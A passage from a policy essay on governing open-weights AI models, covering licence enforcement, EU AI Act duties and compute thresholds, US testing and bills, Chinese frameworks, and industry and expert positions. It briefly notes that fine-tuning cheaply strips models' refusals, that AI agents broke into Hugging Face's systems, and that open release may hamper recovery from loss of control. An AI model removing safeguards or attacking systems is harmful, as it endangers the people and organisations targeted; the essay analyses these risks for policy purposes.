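Developers struggle to find out whether anyone has broken a behavioural-use clause. McDuff and colleagues explain that software can scan public code to detect which projects use a certain model, but can't easily determine what they use it for. Small developers and universities rarely have the staff to investigate.

Commercial conditions are easier to enforce. A company that sells access to K3 has to advertise it, and one with more than $20 million in revenue is worth suing. The public can also see whether a product displays the model's name. The licence gives Moonshot some control over large businesses, which have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but almost none over the people most likely to misuse K3.

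Licences also affect research. Because R1 is under the MIT licence, Perplexity could retrain it and publish R1 1776 without asking DeepSeek. A developer that uses a permissive licence can't withdraw permission if it dislikes a study's findings. Meta can terminate the Llama 3.3 licence of anyone who breaches its terms, and they must then delete the model. A researcher who wants to remove a Llama model's safeguards, or publish copies with deliberate faults for auditors to find, therefore has to check the use policy first.

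For the largest models, researchers also depend on the licence terms for hosting companies. Moonshot's licence places no special condition on a university that retrains K3 on its own machines. But most universities would have to rent a fine-tuning service, and a large company needs an agreement with Moonshot to offer one for K3. Moonshot can therefore influence which large companies offer K3 fine-tuning.

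## Public rules and the positions behind them

A licence has an effect only if the developer chooses suitable terms and enforces them. Governments can also put legal duties on developers who publish models, as the European Union has done. The United States has relied on voluntary testing, while a Chinese standards body has issued advice on open models.

### The European exemption for open models

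The EU's AI Act regulates providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models and put them on the European market. Gomes explains that under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk, meaning that it could cause harm on a very large scale, but the provider can contest this presumption.

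The Act lifts some duties from the providers of open models:

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy on copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
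| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate and attack the model, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

Public weights partly make up for the missing documents, because a company that wants to build on R1 can examine the model itself. The weights don't show which texts the developer trained it on, so the developer still has duties on copyright and training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, because inspecting a dangerous model doesn't make it safer, and a developer who publishes the weights gives up the means to control it.

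To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. Under the guidelines, a licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it makes companies above a certain size ask for separate permission. A qualifying licence may require people to credit the developer and may set proportionate limits on uses that threaten public safety or fundamental rights.

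R1's MIT licence and gpt-oss's Apache-2.0 licence pass this test. Llama's licence fails because of its threshold of 700 million monthly users, and K3's seems to fail because large hosts need Moonshot's agreement.

Whether a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold depends on its training compute, which a common formula estimates as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters active for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek trained V3-Base, the model it turned into R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters. That comes to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a third of the threshold. K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would reach the threshold after 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the much smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion, so K3 has probably passed it and would have the full set of duties under any licence.

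These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin fining providers on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a published model by retraining it can become a provider itself. As a rule of thumb, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model.

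For R1, using the estimate for V3-Base, the threshold is

$$\frac{6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12})}{3} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

Training an adapter on 40,000 examples, as many prompts as Perplexity used for R1 1776, would take about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ operations if each example had 2,000 tokens (80 million in total). That is roughly one sixty-thousandth of the threshold. The real number of operations would be somewhat lower, because the program doesn't have to calculate gradients for the frozen weights. The trainer would need nearly 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold and become a provider.

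Even the training that made R1 a reasoning model would fall far short of the threshold. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 GPU-hours for it, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used for V3. Another company could therefore have done this training on V3-Base without becoming the resulting model's provider under this criterion.

If the modifier can't find out how much compute the original developer used, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other. Training the adapter in the example would still take about 1/1,900 of the lower threshold.

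Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications, those that remove a model's refusals, need almost no computing power. Gomes is right, but lowering the threshold wouldn't help much. Fine-tuning R1 on ten examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations, and a threshold low enough to cover that would also cover nearly every company that adapts a model to its own documents or a neglected language. The paperwork would fall on those companies, since someone building a tool for fraud wouldn't comply. Rules on what the original developer must test before release seem more promising, because they apply to a few large companies that regulators can identify.

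Gomes points out that a company that deploys a modified model can still be liable under the EU's revised product liability rules, and the AI Act's separate rules for finished AI systems may also apply.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

In July 2024, half a year before DeepSeek released R1, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were needed or that they never would be, and recommended monitoring the risks and preparing to act. Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, an opinion article from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, summarises this as a finding that the marginal risks don't justify restrictions, but leaves out how provisional NTIA's advice was.

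President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Officials sped up this work after Anthropic warned in April that its Mythos model was good at finding software vulnerabilities. On 4 August the White House told leading American AI companies that the programme would not test their Chinese rivals' open-weights models, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources. At the time of the report, the government had not published the testing framework and might keep it private.

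This decision doesn't stop the government from examining Chinese models. Anyone can download public weights and test them without the developer's consent, and CAISI had already assessed GLM-5.2 and K3. The programme could also have tested Chinese companies' models early enough to influence a release, but only if the companies had volunteered.

The administration has put more pressure on the chips and data used to build Chinese models. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and of improperly extracting data from American models by distillation. Restrictions on chips and distillation might slow the next open model, but they don't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

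### The bills before Congress

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft AI law on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. They then split the draft into separate bills (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The bill on catastrophic risks is the FRONTIER Act.

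This bill would require large developers to write, publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, securing their model weights and responding to incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). They would also have to report safety incidents and let independent organisations review their work. Within 180 days, the government would have to define what counts as a substantial modification of a model, which Europe does with its one-third criterion.

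Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill covers only developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. By the formula above, K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, ten times as many as K2 had. Unless Moonshot also used an enormous amount of compute for reinforcement learning, the bill wouldn't cover K3, which completed a simulated network attack in the UK AISI and CAISI assessment. The officials in charge could also raise the threshold, which would exclude more open models.

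The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, but by 29 November she had not released the full text. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, and sponsors must reintroduce them. On 2 December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) described the states as acting without a comprehensive federal law.

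The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would mainly promote American open models. It would have the Commerce Department identify what keeps people from using them and work with companies to increase adoption. The department would also have to assess models from "foreign adversaries" for censorship, weak safeguards, and chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and publish comparisons with American models. A House subcommittee passed the bill on 1 September and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026).

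The assessments could be useful, since few other evaluators can afford to test the largest models. But the bill defines qualified open models by who made them, and removing refusals is as easy in an American model as in a Chinese one. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accuses the bill's supporters of double standards for promoting American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones.

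### Chinese advice on open models

China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes national standards, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. According to a summary by Tse and colleagues, the committee advises developers and open-source communities to agree on shared safety rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities that come with a downloaded model, and specify which uses they prohibit.

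The licences of R1 and K3 don't list prohibited uses, and Alibaba keeps its usage policy for Qwen separate from the licences. Developers could easily add a prominent list of prohibited uses to every download page, which might influence companies and hosting services even if it doesn't influence criminals.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 gives developers more detailed advice. It accompanies a general framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab that assumes a developer can monitor and withdraw its model. Tse and colleagues worked out what has to change when the developer can do neither.

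They ask developers to judge a release on four dimensions. The first is the deployment environment, or where people run the model and under what oversight. The second is the threat source, which is whoever or whatever could cause harm with the model. The third is enabling capability, which is what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards and trained it further. The fourth is societal resilience, or how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

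The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb. For example, a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous where companies install security updates within hours than where they take months.

Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for open release. An openly released model becomes available to everyone at once, from ordinary users to teams with resources like the developer's, and one skilled team can remove the safeguards for all the others. An ability that is acceptable in a model behind a company's controls may therefore be too dangerous in an openly released one.

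A developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, it can publish the weights with documentation and continued monitoring. In the yellow zone, it should restrict or stage the release, for instance by giving access only to vetted researchers. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of staging. Security partners tested the model first, then other users got access through an API, and Z.AI published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

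The reasoning is sound, but the framework leaves the hardest decision to the developer. It recommends an overall judgement and gives no score at which an open release becomes unacceptable. Two careful developers could therefore apply it to GLM-5.3 and reach opposite conclusions. That model refused none of Irregular's simulated attacks and nearly matched Mythos Preview at producing exploits, yet Z.AI published it.

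Societal resilience is also difficult to use as a criterion for releasing weights publicly. Tse and colleagues say that the same model can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another, but a developer can't publish weights only for well-prepared countries. To be safe, it would have to consider the least prepared places where the model could do serious harm.

The framework does not list loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control, among the risks that open release makes worse. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk compared with keeping a model closed, and will add it to the list if such evidence appears. Loss of control still matters for release decisions because Tse and colleagues adopt the general framework's red lines, which include it.

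The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were closed models, which gives this choice some support. But OpenAI could trace the attack to its own models and act on it, which no developer could do for a downloaded copy. Publishing weights also lets thousands of people retrain a model without supervision, and some of them could cause emergent misalignment by accident. None of this proves that open release makes loss of control more likely, but it gives good reason to think recovery would be harder. The framework would be more cautious if it treated the question as open and required developers to test it.

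### The industry letter for open weights

In July 2026 about two dozen companies and groups, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed a letter about open models, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted on X. Global Times quotes the letter as warning against "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". The Townhall opinion column *America Won’t Win the AI Race by Closing Itself Off* (2026) quotes what seems to be the same letter as saying that blanket restrictions would leave critical technology with only a few providers.

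The economic argument for open models is strong. The column cites Georgia Tech research that found open models cost an average of about $0.23 per million tokens to use, compared with $1.86 for closed ones. Several companies can host the same open model, so they have to compete on price. The researchers also found that open models had about 90% of closed models' performance at release and caught up within about 13 weeks, down from 27 a year earlier.

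The 13-week figure also supports the case for caution. If open models catch up that quickly, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will be available for anyone to download about three months later, which leaves little time to prepare. Epoch's estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities allows more time, but not much. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since companies that run open models themselves need chips. The letter opposes premature and blanket restrictions, which is compatible with rules based on what a particular model can do.

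Andreessen Horowitz also argues that American developers published fewer open models because lawmakers spent two years treating such models as a threat, and that Chinese developers filled the gap. The threat of regulation may have discouraged some companies, but other causes must have mattered too, because Meta released its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024, in the middle of that period. American companies also earn a great deal by selling access to closed models.

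Others want the government to encourage safer American models. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) argues that the government should make this a national priority, since most of the capable open models are now Chinese. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

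The institute concedes that such models would have to be good enough to beat the Chinese ones but still safe enough to publish, and that this range is narrow. It narrows further as Chinese models improve. A model that programmers would prefer to K3.1 Pro would probably also be very good at hacking, because developers have not yet found a way to separate programming skill from hacking skill.

### Anthropic's call for mandatory tests

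Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the government to require safety reviews of both open and closed models. Under a voluntary programme, the developers who care least about safety can stay out. A review before release is also the last chance to stop an open model.

Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, objects that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours of completing its process. That is a fair criticism of a law that specifies particular tests, but a law can instead require testing and leave the details to an agency, much as the FRONTIER Act would leave its detailed rules to officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed a regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, in which AI companies would have a large say over safety reviews. Such a regulator could update tests quickly, but the companies might use their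 influence to keep the tests easy.

A bigger problem is jurisdiction. American law could forbid American cloud companies to host an untested model, which would affect many people because most users can't run a model like K3 themselves. But it couldn't stop Moonshot from publishing the weights in China, or a well-equipped criminal from downloading them. Townhall's column argues that restrictions would therefore mostly handicap American developers. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would reduce this problem.

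Under the same pass mark, an open model might also fail while an equally capable closed model passed, because evaluators can reasonably test the closed model with its filters in place but should test the open one after modifying it as an attacker would. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from that. But the difference in risk is real, and Tse and colleagues, who include a developer of open models, cite it as their reason for lower thresholds.

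### The Open-Weight Paradox

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models without offering an alternative could make the world less safe. Most countries can't train a frontier model. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those have the graphics processors AI needs. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance. If other countries lose legal access to open models, Gomes expects people there to turn to informal channels, smuggled hardware and providers outside Western rules, where nobody can audit what they do.

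The strongest evidence for this comes from export controls on chips. In 2025 US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors in about eight months. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

The smuggling and the survey show that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions did more harm than good. At around $30,000 per chip, $160 million buys about 5,300. Moonshot alone reportedly has an agreement to use about 20,000. If the controls kept many more chips than that out of reach, they may have worked despite the smuggling. The survey concerned public AI services that employers had banned, not a government preventing the release of a model. Once weights are public, they are much easier to smuggle than chips, so the argument is strongest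 against restricting existing models and weaker against a decision not to publish a new one.

Gomes would keep weights open and put controls in the hardware. Chips could verify what software they run, log training and limit large unapproved workloads. An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency could oversee the system. Gomes acknowledges problems with existing chips, with verification at that scale and with civil liberties.

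The proposal also shares a weakness that Gomes identifies in the EU's rules. Removing a model's refusals takes so little computing that a limit on large workloads wouldn't catch it, and many modified models are small enough to run on existing laptops. Hardware controls might help with the largest models, which need data-centre chips, but only after new chips replace most of the old ones.

The argument about unequal access is harder for supporters of restrictions to answer. They could offer poorer countries subsidised access to closed models, as Gomes suggests for one of the alternatives. That would give those countries the capability, but they would have to send their data abroad and depend on foreign companies that could end the service.

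### The expert reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports neither a general ban nor unrestricted release. According to Tse and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. Like OpenAI's researchers, they worry that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases. They also note that it is still unclear who is responsible when someone modifies an open model and causes harm.

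The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which an international group of scientists updated in July 2026, emphasises that open release can't be reversed. If two choices seem about equally good, it makes sense to choose the reversible one while waiting for better evidence.

Delaying a release also has drawbacks for researchers, defenders and customers, and it protects people only if other developers don't publish something equally capable in the meantime. Caution is therefore most valuable for a model that would be clearly ahead of every open alternative. For a model that only matches them, a short delay for worst-case tests does little harm, but withholding the weights indefinitely would achieve much less than it would for a leading model.

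An independent UN scientific panel concluded in July 2026 that the world urgently needs shared, standardised risk thresholds. Tse and colleagues report that nobody had yet set any specifically for open-weights models. Until someone does, each developer decides how much risk to accept, and the most permissive developer sets the limit on what anyone can download.
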